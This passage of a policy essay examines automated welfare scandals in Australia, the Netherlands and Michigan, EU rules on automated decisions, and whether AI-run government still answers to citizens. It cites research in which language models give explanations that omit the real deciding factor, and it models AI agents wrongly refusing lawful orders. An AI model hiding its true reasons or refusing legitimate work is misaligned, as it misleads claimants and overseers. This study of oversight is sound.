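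The government asserted unlawful debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. By the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy public criticism, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears appeals against benefit decisions, repeatedly rejected income averaging. But its first tier did not publish its rulings, and the department avoided appealing to the tier that did. People who won their appeals escaped their debts, but the department kept sending the same letters to everyone else. The royal commission's report also strongly criticised the Ombudsman's and Information Commissioner's offices, which should have protected the public, according to barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

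The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, while a test case backed by Victoria Legal Aid was before the Federal Court and a class action was just beginning. Australians had voted in two national elections since the scheme began. By the second, in May 2019, the criticism was widely known, but the legal advice was still secret.

A settlement in 2021 paid victims about A$112 million. The royal commission then released thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen. These documents supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been reckless about whether it was. In June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation. The New Daily (2026) reports that about 125,000 people have registered for a share and that the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, well over what cabinet had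 hoped to save. The court expects the last payments in July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax office pays childcare benefit in advance and later calculates how much each family was entitled to. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), a report by the Dutch House of Representatives, explains why small mistakes became ruinous. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on legislation, recommended a hardship clause for extreme cases. The cabinet refused, in effect because the benefits office "should operate like a machine". Under the "all or nothing" approach that followed, a parent who had received €10,000 but failed to pay €300 of her own share of the childcare costs could have to repay all of it.

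In 2013 the tax office added a risk model that learned from earlier correct and incorrect applications. One of its several dozen indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that applicants without Dutch nationality got higher risk scores and that the tax office suspended payments as soon as the model selected an application. The officials who reviewed the case could not see which information had produced the score. Parents who asked what was wrong with their papers often got no answer.

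Much of the harm, however, came from people and from the law. The tax office received €25 million a year for extra checks and had to recover that much by reducing wrongly awarded benefits. Officials stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected a childcare agency. They also assumed, without checking, that parents accused of fraud who owed more than €3,000 had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. Those parents could not get an affordable repayment plan. A witness told a later inquiry, "They were not automated decisions," according to NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023).

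The National Ombudsman had been warning about harsh fraud policy since 2010. Administrative courts still upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019, when the highest administrative court abandoned it. Successive ministers told the 2020 inquiry that they had not known what their officials were doing to parents, and the inquiry found that parliament had repeatedly received incomplete, inaccurate or late information. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, but two months later voters again made Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party the largest in parliament. Voters can punish a government for an error once it is visible, but they may care more about other things.

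A second inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), found that cabinet, parliament and courts had all failed and that the patterns behind the affair persisted. Parliament had passed poor laws, then failed to repair them, and its members had pushed for a tough line on fraud. Parliament therefore helped cause the affair, and more parliamentary control over the software would not have been enough to prevent it.

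Redress has been slow too. According to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), 69,577 parents had applied by the end of 2025, and the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims. They received an average of about €40,400. The Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house of parliament, puts the total at more than €1.7 billion. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) reports that courts also took 3,104 children from affected families, though the figure doesn't show how many of those removals the affair caused.

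The redress programme has also made errors. Its quick initial test missed about 14,740 parents, a third of all recognised victims, whom a fuller assessment later identified. The newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents who were not victims had received compensation. The government had believed parents who said they never got a warning letter, although records suggested that many had (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026).

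In the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), State Secretary Sandra Palmen, who runs the programme, rejects the report. She argues that the records show only that the office sent a standard letter, and that parents could be victims on several grounds. She also refuses to reassess the cases, because that would leave parents in uncertainty again. Her reasons are humane, but without a reassessment the public will probably never learn how accurate the compensation was.

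### MiDAS

After the 2008 crisis, unemployment in Michigan reached 15.3 per cent, and the state's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010 (University of Michigan, 2024). In October 2013 the agency began to use the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find fraud. A federal appeals court described the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). If a claimant's records did not match an employer's, the system sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer checked. It treated a missing reply as evidence of fraud. Like Robodebt, it also spread people's earnings evenly over a longer period. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount.

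Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system had flagged 53,633 cases by August 2015. An early review of some of them found that 93 per cent of the fraud findings were wrong. This rate applies to findings no human had reviewed, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*.

Robert Charette's article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018), reports the results of a larger review. It found that 85 per cent of 40,195 fully automated fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of 22,589 findings in which a person had played some part. Human involvement may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. But if 44 per cent of an agency's fraud findings are wrong even with human involvement, it doesn't have a working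 safeguard.

The state auditor found that only 8 per cent of appealed fraud findings stood, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Appeals should have exposed the problem quickly, but the auditor also found that the agency had not properly notified the people it accused in 2014, so they could not appeal in time. There can be few appeals because few decisions are wrong or because few people know about the decisions.

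The agency ended its fully automated findings in 2015, after lawyers, a trade union and several claimants had sued it. Compensation took much longer. The agency announced refunds of $20.8 million, which critics quoted by Michigan Building Trades called far too little for families who had lost homes or gone bankrupt. The state then argued that the victims could not sue it for damages. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that they could, which preserved the claims of about 40,000 people, as Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) reports. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024) describes the terms of the settlement, which received final approval in January 2024. Michigan Public (2022) notes that it did not cover everyone the system had wrongly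 accused.

### SyRI

The Dutch government's System Risk Indication (SyRI) linked data from several public bodies to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. A law of January 2014 allowed it to use 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, property and housing. If the combined data matched a secret risk model, the ministry issued a "risk report" naming the person as worth investigating. The ministry could keep the report for two years and give it to the police on request, and it did not have to tell the person about the report. Several of the five projects launched from 2015 onwards targeted particular neighbourhoods.

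Civil liberties groups, a trade union federation and two writers challenged the law. The government told the court that SyRI was only a simple decision tree that compared existing files. It refused to disclose the model, saying that people could then change their behaviour to avoid detection. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) records that the judges therefore could not verify this description. They accepted that fraud was a serious problem and that the state could use new technology against it. But they struck the law down in February 2020 because its use was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable", which breached the right to private life.

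The court stopped SyRI without requiring proof that it had wronged a particular person. People could hardly have collected such proof, because the model was secret and the state did not tell them when it had flagged them. This is the best reply to supporters of strict fraud control, who could object that the court removed a useful tool without evidence of harm. OpenGlobalRights calls the judgment a pioneering example of resistance to digital welfare systems on human rights grounds.

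### Time to correction

The table compares the four cases. Some schemes have clearer start dates than others. Courts were already considering the all-or-nothing approach in 2010, and SyRI had forerunners before its law took effect.

| | Robodebt | Childcare benefits | MiDAS | SyRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule or model | Income spread evenly over fortnights | Full repayment after any error; self-learning risk model from 2013 | Automatic fraud findings from mismatched records | Secret risk model applied to linked data |
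| People affected | About 433,000 | 43,753 recognised victims | 53,633 flagged cases | Unknown |
| Error | Debts without a legal basis | Penalties out of proportion; citizenship used as a risk factor | Most automated findings false | Nobody outside could check the model |
| Who noticed | Government lawyers, recipients, tribunal members | Parents, officials, the Ombudsman | Claimants, their lawyers, the state auditor | Civil liberties groups |
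| Safeguards that failed | Legal advice, tribunal, Ombudsman | Ministers, parliament, courts | Notice, human review, appeal | Notice, disclosure |
| Who stopped it | Government, facing lawsuits | Highest administrative court | Agency, facing a lawsuit | District court |
| Start to halt | 4 years 4 months | At least 9 years | 1 year 10 months | 6 years 1 month |
| Redress to date | A$112 million paid in the first settlement; A$475 million approved in the second | More than €1.7 billion by the end of 2025 | $20.8 million in refunds; $20 million settlement | Law lost its force; no payments |

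Correction includes both ending a practice and repairing the harm it has done, and each takes time. Michigan stopped its system soonest, but its victims waited more than eight years after that for the final settlement. By June 2026, more than 20,000 parents in the Netherlands had applied for compensation for further damage. Palmen wrote that the original procedure for those claims would have taken another ten to twenty years, so the government has moved them to faster procedures and hopes to finish by the end of 2027.

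Delay does more harm when a system is fast. Robodebt reached an average of about 8,300 people a month for 52 months. A scheme that wronged people ten times as fast would harm as many in about five months. An assessor should therefore record three dates for each serious error: when it began, when someone responsible received a credible warning, and when the practice stopped. A long gap between the start and the warning means errors are hard to see. If the gap between the warning and the halt is longer, as it was with Robodebt, better monitoring would have helped less than making officials act on what they already knew.

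### How much blame belongs to the software

None of these systems resembled a modern language model. Robodebt's central step was simple division, and the Dutch repayment rule needed no computer. Governments chose to put the burden of proof on claimants, impose harsh penalties and ignore warnings. The software let them treat many more people this way with fewer staff. Most of what went wrong was therefore not a failure of AI, but these cases are still good evidence of how well democratic institutions correct bulk administrative decisions.

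The four cases are also a selected sample, because inquiries investigate disasters, so they cannot show what share of automated systems go wrong. Nobody has a good count of the systems that never caused a scandal, and cities often resist outside inspection. Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, asked dozens of cities about their welfare-fraud algorithms, and only Rotterdam was willing to share its code.

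Replacing software with human officials would not by itself make benefit decisions accurate. In Britain, officials decide claims for the main disability benefit, and in recent years tribunals have ruled for the claimant in about two thirds of the appeals they heard. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this doesn't mean that two thirds of all decisions are wrong. The same caution applies to Michigan's 8 per cent.

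*Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (MIT Technology Review, with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, 2025) describes the city's attempt to build a fairer system for choosing which welfare applications to examine more closely. The system, Smart Check, used 15 characteristics, left out nationality and gender, and was simple enough for staff to see what each characteristic contributed to a score. The city also consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients, which opposed the project.

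The first version of Smart Check wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants. The developers gave some past cases more weight in the training data, which reduced the difference. In a live pilot in 2023, Smart Check instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at picking applications to investigate. The city ended the project that November.

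Amsterdam decided to run a pilot before relying on the system, measured errors for each group, and stopped within months. This is better evidence about whether errors get corrected than about whether fair prediction of fraud is possible, since one pilot can't show that it is impossible. The caseworkers' biases probably received less scrutiny than the software's, so the comparison doesn't show that the old method was fair.

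Other automated systems work with little controversy. Since 2019 Estonia has offered family benefits without waiting for parents to apply. After a birth enters the population register, software works out which benefits the parents can receive and sends them an offer to confirm online. This system has several advantages that an automated fraud check lacks. Parents can notice a missing offer and contact the office, or spot a wrong amount by comparing it with the published rate. The state already holds the relevant facts, the rule leaves little to judgement, and a mistake usually delays a payment without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

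### What current AI changes

A simple rule produces the same error every time. In Australia this harmed many people, but they could recognise each other's letters, and one legal argument could defeat every debt based on averaging. A language model that reads whole case files may weigh the same kind of evidence differently from one claimant to the next. Suppose an office makes 10,000 wrong decisions and 500 people appeal. One ruling can correct all 10,000 if they come from the same rule, but if each error has its own cause, 500 successful appeals still leave 9,500 people with a wrong decision.

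AI can also write a convincing justification for almost any outcome. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations gave other reasons and almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested later models by slipping hints into questions. When the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

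Current models may do better, but a ministry can't assume that they do. A refusal letter that cites the correct paragraph of the law and the claimant's own documents may still leave out the deciding factor. By contrast, the accusations sent to Michigan's victims were crude enough to look wrong. Human officials also rationalise their decisions, but a tribunal can question them about it.

Fewer officials will be in a position to object, and objections matter even when superiors ignore them. The lawyers who doubted Robodebt in 2014 did not stop it, but their advice later helped the royal commission show who had known what. In the Netherlands, Palmen, a legal adviser at the benefits office, wrote a memo in 2017 arguing that the office had wronged parents and should compensate them. Her superiors set it aside, but it later became important evidence. An AI system that processes claims leaves no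 such memo unless somebody designs it to report doubts to a person outside the department.

AI makes some kinds of correction easier. An auditor can rerun a model on 1,000 old claims in an afternoon with only the claimants' birthplace changed, but cannot ask a caseworker to do the same. If the recommendations change with a fact that the law treats as irrelevant, the auditor has found discrimination without needing the model's explanation. An office could also use AI to search its closed files for people affected by a newly discovered error, and claimants could use it to write better appeals. These advantages depend on the agency keeping the old version of the model and its records, and letting someone independent use them.

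### What the law requires

The best-known rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The rule has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. When the basis is a contract or consent, people can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

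The word "solely" in Article 22 leaves a gap, since an agency can have an official approve each result. In the SyRI case, the claimants argued that a risk report was an automated decision. The court agreed that such a report significantly affected a person's private life, but it did not decide whether Article 22 applied because its review under human rights law did not depend on the answer.

The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed the gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for banks. SCHUFA argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, decided whether to lend. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could cover a fraud score that a benefits office nearly always follows. A claimant would need evidence of how heavily officials rely on the score. The override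 rates and blind samples described earlier would provide it, but most agencies do not collect those figures, and a claimant cannot.

A second ruling, in February 2025, dealt with explanations. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to learn, in a form she could understand, the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. A bare mathematical formula would not be enough. If Dun & Bradstreet claimed the information was a trade secret, it would have to show it to a court or regulator, which would decide how much she could see. If the Dutch government had faced the same requirement over SyRI, the judges could at least have checked whether the system really was a simple decision tree.

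National law can set a firmer limit. Since 2017 Germany's law on administrative procedure has allowed fully automated decisions only where a statute permits them and the office has no discretion. This rules out automating a judgement about "exceptional hardship", though a child benefit with a fixed rate could qualify. The law does not, however, stop an official from accepting a model's recommendation in every hardship case.

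The EU's AI Act goes further on paper. It classes as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Suppliers must manage risks, check their data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Before using such a system, public bodies must assess its effects on people's rights and tell the people it affects that it will be used. The Act also entitles anyone significantly harmed by a decision to a clear explanation of the system's role in it.

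An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties on governments and companies to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Businesses had argued, correctly, that the technical standards were not ready. But agencies can introduce many systems in the meantime, and Robodebt lasted only four years. The Act will also miss some of the most harmful designs, because its definition of AI leaves out programs that only carry out rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging would probably fall outside it.

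The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it must make enough information available for people to contest decisions that AI makes or substantially informs, and must give them an effective way to complain. They must also try to protect democratic institutions from AI that undermines them. These duties are broad, and each state chooses how to carry them out. The convention creates no court where people can bring claims. It may be most useful as a standard for national judges and legislators to cite.

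### Explanation, appeal, audit and a human decision

An explanation lets a person see whether an office has used a wrong fact or the wrong rule. Dutch parents who were told a signature was missing could have supplied it. Explanations fail when the office doesn't know the reason itself, as with the childcare risk score, or when the stated reason played no part in the decision. The most useful explanations state what would have changed the result, such as "you would have qualified if your savings had been below €7,000". An auditor can test this by changing the savings figure and running the case again.

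Appeals bring in somebody who can reverse a decision, but they work badly for people who are ill, afraid or short of money, the people who most need benefits. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that some recipients could not respond to Robodebt letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress. An agency can measure how many errors appeals miss by having independent reviewers re-decide 500 randomly chosen refused claims, whether or not they were appealed. If reviewers reverse 20 per cent while only 1 per cent of refused claimants win an appeal, appeals are missing nearly all the errors.

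Independent auditors need not wait for a complaint, and they can see patterns that no claimant could. Michigan's auditor found both the failed accusations and the missing notices, but only after the automated findings had ended. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the childcare model had discriminated, nearly two years after the tax office stopped using the citizenship indicator. Audits come late when the auditor learns of a system only from a scandal, and they fail if the agency controls what the auditor sees. A law could require agencies, before they use a system, to give the auditor the system and all legal advice about it.

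A right to a human decision has the widest appeal, because a person can consider circumstances that nobody foresaw, but it protects people least when it is the only safeguard. The experiments on oversight described earlier give little reason to expect that officials will catch most errors, and Michigan's reviewers missed a great many. Dutch parents dealt for years with human officials and judges, who applied a rule that allowed no leniency. The right protects people best when the official first assesses the evidence without seeing the machine's answer, has enough time, and may depart from the standard result in a hard case.

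All four remedies are weaker if they help only the person who asks. Australia's tribunal corrected individual debts but left the scheme in place. A government could close this gap by requiring that, whenever an appeal succeeds because of a fault in a rule or a system, the agency find everyone else affected by that fault, correct their decisions and publish how many there were. If such a duty had existed in 2017, the tribunal's rulings could have ended Robodebt more than two years earlier. The duty would help less with a model whose errors have no common cause. If an agency cannot find the others affected by a confirmed error, it has a strong reason not to let that model decide.

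## Whether a government that needs fewer people still answers to them

Courts, appeals and elections restrain a government only if it abides by their results. Governments have had a practical reason to do so, because they need people to pay taxes, work, follow the rules and serve in the army. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could remove that reason. They describe elections as explicit control over the state, and the state's dependence on its citizens as implicit control. They think the implicit control may matter more, and that people overlook it because no state has ever existed without it.

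A simple model shows how a government's need for people affects whether it answers to them. Suppose a president loses an election and would gain *G* by staying in office anyway. With probability *p*, people act together to withhold their taxes, labour and obedience, and the president loses *D*. Courts, parties and habit impose a further loss *K*. The president has reason to leave if *pD* + *K* > *G*. With *G* = 10, *p* = 0.4 and *D* = 40, the expected loss from resistance is 16, which is enough even without institutions. If AI cuts *D* to 20 because the state needs people less, and *p* to 0.3 because surveillance makes protest harder to organise, the expected loss falls to 6. The president then has reason to leave only if *K* is more than 4, so the outcome depends on institutions that made no difference before.

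### Taxes, labour, compliance and soldiers

Most governments rely largely on taxes their people pay, so they gain when people are healthy, skilled and productive. If AI systems generated most of a country's income, its government could fund itself from the profits of a few companies and would lose little revenue when ordinary people became poorer.

Workers can also stop working. In April 1893 Belgian workers went on a general strike for the vote, and within days parliament granted it to all men aged 25 and over, though it gave some of them extra votes. A strike like that would have much less force if employers could hand the work to machines.

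Governments also rely on most people to obey most rules without coercion. In 1990 millions of people in Britain refused to pay the poll tax, a flat charge on each adult, and the following year the government announced that it would abolish the tax. A tax office with good AI could find every non-payer and take the money from their accounts. It would catch more cheats, but people would also lose a way to defeat a tax they think unjust.

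According to Kulveit and colleagues, a government that relies on soldiers and police officers cannot do too much harm to the families it recruits from, and individual officers can refuse its orders. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would weaken both restraints.

Citizens could lose control of their government without anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to adopt AI because it makes administration cheaper and because rival states are adopting it. The results might look good at first, with less crime, less petty corruption and better services. Elections would continue and politicians would still formally decide, but votes would have less and less influence as politicians came to depend on AI systems to advise them on which laws to pass, write those laws and interpret existing ones.

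*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates a similar decline, in which people's capacity to govern falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as procedures for contesting decisions. These time ranges come from equations Sahoo chose, not from observations of any government, so they are not a forecast.

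### Why rulers granted rights

Kulveit and colleagues rely on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that European rulers gave their subjects a say because they needed money and men for war. Subjects who could withhold these could bargain, and over centuries the bargains led to parliaments and rights.

But Tilly also described rulers who took what they needed by force. Russia's tsars depended heavily on serfs for grain and soldiers, yet serfs had almost no rights. Dependence gives people influence only if they can withhold what the state needs. In the model above, serfs had a high *D* and a very low *p*. AI surveillance could therefore weaken citizens long before AI replaced their labour.

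Rulers who need people may also try to mould them. Kulveit and colleagues count public education among the benefits people get when the state depends on them, and cite Agustina Paglayan's *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022). But Paglayan argues that governments often expanded primary schooling after civil conflict to teach obedience.

Economists disagree about why elites extended the vote. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that they did it to prevent revolution. The poor would not have believed a promise to share wealth, because the rich could break it once the unrest passed. The vote gave the poor lasting power to secure redistribution. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue instead in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004) that much of the elite wanted a larger electorate because it would change what politicians offered.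 Politicians could not win over so many voters with personal favours, so they had to offer things that benefit everyone, such as the sewers and clean water that Britain's growing cities needed.

If elites shared power because they feared revolution, they would have less reason to share it with a population that automated police could easily control. If they shared power to get better public services, they would still have that reason after AI replaced most workers, as long as they used the same services as everyone else.

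Both theories explain why elites granted the vote, but not whether they would take it away if those reasons disappeared. In 1971 the United States lowered the voting age to 18, largely because it was sending men to fight in Vietnam before they were old enough to vote. It ended conscription two years later, but 18-year-olds kept the vote.

### The evidence from oil states

States funded largely by oil are the closest thing to a test of whether a government that needs less from its people still answers to them, because they can tax their people little. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for differences such as income. He found some evidence for three explanations: oil states can buy support with low taxes and generous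 spending, they can afford stronger security forces, and their people are slower to move into the industrial and service jobs that tend to produce independent political groups.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the claim that relying on oil and minerals makes countries less democratic in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Oil-rich countries may have been undemocratic for other reasons. The Gulf monarchies, for example, were undemocratic before anyone found oil there. Haber and Menaldo therefore compared each country with itself over time, using data going back as far as 1800, and found that growing reliance on these resources did not generally have this effect.

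Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the effect appears in the same data from about 1980 onwards. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Governments then nationalised the industry and took the money. This explanation seems plausible, but they proposed it after the earlier result was known, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

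If they are right, AI's effect on a government will depend on who collects the profits. A state that owned or heavily taxed its AI companies would resemble an oil state after nationalisation. A country that rented its AI from foreign firms might have the opposite problem and collect too little from anyone.

The research is also more convincing about autocracies, where oil seems to help rulers stay in power, than about established democracies. Norway is the best-known example of a democracy that grew rich from oil. Fair Tax Mark's *Corporate income tax contribution across the world is the highest this century* lists it among twelve countries that get more than 40 per cent of their tax revenue from companies. This income is volatile. The OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* records that it fell by 2.2 per cent of GDP in 2024 alone. The government saves its oil revenue in a fund and aims to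 spend only about 3 per cent of the fund's value a year.

Norway had democratic institutions long before drillers found its first big oil field in 1969. It had a constitution from 1814, governments that answered to parliament from 1884, and votes for all men from 1898 and for women from 1913. It therefore shows that an established democracy can absorb this kind of revenue, which is encouraging because today's democracies are more like the Norway of 1969 than the Gulf monarchies. But oil never replaced most Norwegian workers, who still run the economy and pay substantial taxes on what they earn and buy. AI could reduce the state's need for both their work and their taxes.

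### What happens to taxes if pay becomes profit

Governments now depend on people's earnings for much of their tax revenue. In the average member of the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, social contributions provided 25.5 per cent of tax revenue in 2023, personal income tax 23.7 per cent and corporate income tax 11.9 per cent, according to *Revenue Statistics 2025* (OECD, 2025). Some personal income tax comes from pensions, investments and self-employment, but the OECD estimates that employees' pay accounted for about 70 per cent of it across 29 countries (6.0 of the 8.6 per cent of GDP that the tax raised). If we apply that share to the average member and treat all social contributions as taxes on pay, employees' pay provides about 42 per cent of tax revenue (25.5 + 0.70 × 23.7).

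Now suppose half of all pay becomes company profit. The Irish Times' *Taxes on wages hit 10-year high across OECD countries* (2026) reports that taxes in OECD countries took an average of 35.1 per cent of the cost of employing a single person on the average wage in 2025. The average corporate tax rate in 2026 is 21.2 per cent, according to the OECD's *Corporate Tax Statistics 2026* (2026), though that average includes many countries outside the OECD. For every 100 units of revenue the government collects today, it would lose 21 in taxes on pay and gain 21 × 21.2/35.1, or about 12.7, in taxes on profit.

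| Source of revenue | Now | After half of pay becomes profit | Share of the new total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' pay | 42.0 | 21.0 | 23% |
| Other personal income | 7.2 | 7.2 | 8% |
| Company profits | 11.9 | 24.6 | 27% |
| Consumption | 31.3 | 31.3 | 34% |
| Property and other | 7.6 | 7.6 | 8% |
| Total | 100 | 91.7 | 100% |

Total revenue falls by about 8 per cent, while the combined share of personal income tax and social contributions falls from 49 to 31 per cent. Companies would then pay more than employees do.

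The table assumes that everything else stays the same. But people who lost their pay would buy less, which would reduce taxes on consumption, while owners would pay some tax on their dividends. Companies might also report profits in low-tax countries, and the OECD still finds signs that multinationals do this. If half of the new profit escaped tax, revenue would fall by 15 per cent instead of 8. A government that could tax the new profit at 35.1 per cent would lose no revenue.

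Half is also an extreme assumption. Wenger (2026), in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, estimates that over the next 15 years AI could displace 10 to 15 per cent of the hours Americans work. If 15 per cent of pay became profit in the average OECD country and nobody found new work, the share of revenue from personal income tax and social contributions would fall only from 49 to 44 per cent. The fall would probably be larger in the United States, where taxes on labour provide about two-thirds of federal revenue and Wenger expects AI to affect highly paid workers most.

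ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income* (2026) argues that even this is too pessimistic, because displaced workers will find other jobs, as they did after earlier waves of automation. ITIF, an American think tank that favours rapid adoption of technology, calculates that workers' share of national income would have to drop from 57 to about 52 per cent in a single year before federal revenue fell. Over the past 73 years, the share has declined by an average of only 0.1 percentage points a year. Because economic growth would make up for smaller losses, the share would have to fall to about 21 per cent for revenue to stay below its starting level for ten years.

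This is a good reply to people who fear the government will run out of money, but Kulveit and colleagues worry about a government that has plenty of money and gets little of it from its people. In ITIF's own model, growth can keep revenue stable while workers' share of income falls by more than half.

Governments could tax people's spending instead of their pay. Korinek and Lockwood (2025), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, expect this to become a main source of revenue if AI displaces human labour. They think taxing human consumption may no longer raise enough at a later stage, when autonomous AI systems use a growing share of resources themselves. A consumption tax gives the government an interest in what people can afford. But that interest would be weak if most people lived on a state benefit, because the tax would only recover part of what the government had paid them. Kulveit and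 colleagues add that such benefits would protect people from poverty but also give the state economic power over them.

### Officials who refuse orders

Officials' influence over a government does not depend on paying for it. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out of the chamber and that he had not done so. Within three hours of the declaration, lawmakers voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in 2025, it said the lawmakers had been able to vote partly because soldiers and police had carried out their duties passively.

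Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems, if governments can control them, will not challenge authority out of personal conviction, which makes them attractive to leaders who want more control. AI also reduces the number of separate decisions a leader depends on. Suppose an unlawful order needs 20 commanders to carry it out, and each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If copies of one AI system with the same 10 per cent chance of refusing replace the commanders, and all respond alike, the chance is 90 per cent. Real commanders watch one another, so both refusal and obedience spread, but a leader still has to worry about the consciences of many people rather than the instructions given to one system.

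Officials also obstruct lawful orders. James Jeffrey, an American envoy for Syria, said in 2020 that his team had played "shell games" to hide from American leaders how many troops remained there after President Donald Trump ordered a withdrawal. Trump had the authority to order it, even though many people thought it unwise, and voters who supported it had reason to feel cheated. In 2015 Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, refused to issue marriage licences after the Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples could marry. Such cases may be unusual, since John Brehm and Scott Gates found in *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage* (1997) that most American officials work hard and few deliberately undermine policy.

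Replacing officials with obedient software would therefore give voters more control over a government that acts lawfully but less protection from one that breaks the law. The loss seems larger than the gain, because voters can remove a government that fails to overcome obstruction by officials but may not be able to remove one that sends troops into parliament.

### AI systems that refuse orders

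A government could try to keep the protection by using AI that refuses unlawful orders. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, argues that AI agents in government should have to obey the law even when their superiors tell them to break it. Some companies already train models to refuse in certain cases. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic instructs them not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself asks.

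AI agents that reliably refuse unlawful orders could protect people better than human conscience does. Software has no job or family to fear for, and an inspector can test it in advance. But lawyers often disagree about what is lawful, and even a low error rate would produce many wrong refusals. Suppose a government's AI agents receive 100,000 orders a year, of which 100 are unlawful, and refuse 95 per cent of the unlawful orders and 1 per cent of the lawful ones. They would refuse 95 unlawful orders and 999 lawful ones, so about ten out of eleven refusals would be wrong. Ministers would soon, and reasonably, demand a way to override the agents.

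Most refusals should delay an order rather than block it. The system could hold the order for a day and notify a judge or a parliamentary inspector, who would decide whether it went ahead. The system could still block a short list of orders without exception, such as an order to prevent a legislature from meeting. Even when human refusal fails to stop an order, it often lets other people learn about the order in time to act, and the delay and notice would preserve this.

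Somebody must still decide what the system will refuse to do. If the supplier writes the rules, an unelected company limits what an elected government can do, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. If the executive writes them, a president who plans to break the law can change them first. A legislature has the best claim to write them, because voters elect it and it already decides what officials may do. The law would also need to stop the executive from changing the rules alone, for instance by requiring a court to approve each new version.

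An inspector could test the system by sending it mock orders, such as one to list everyone who donated to the opposition, and repeat the test after every update. The ministry must not be able to run a second, unrestricted model alongside the one the inspector tests.

### Objections to the argument

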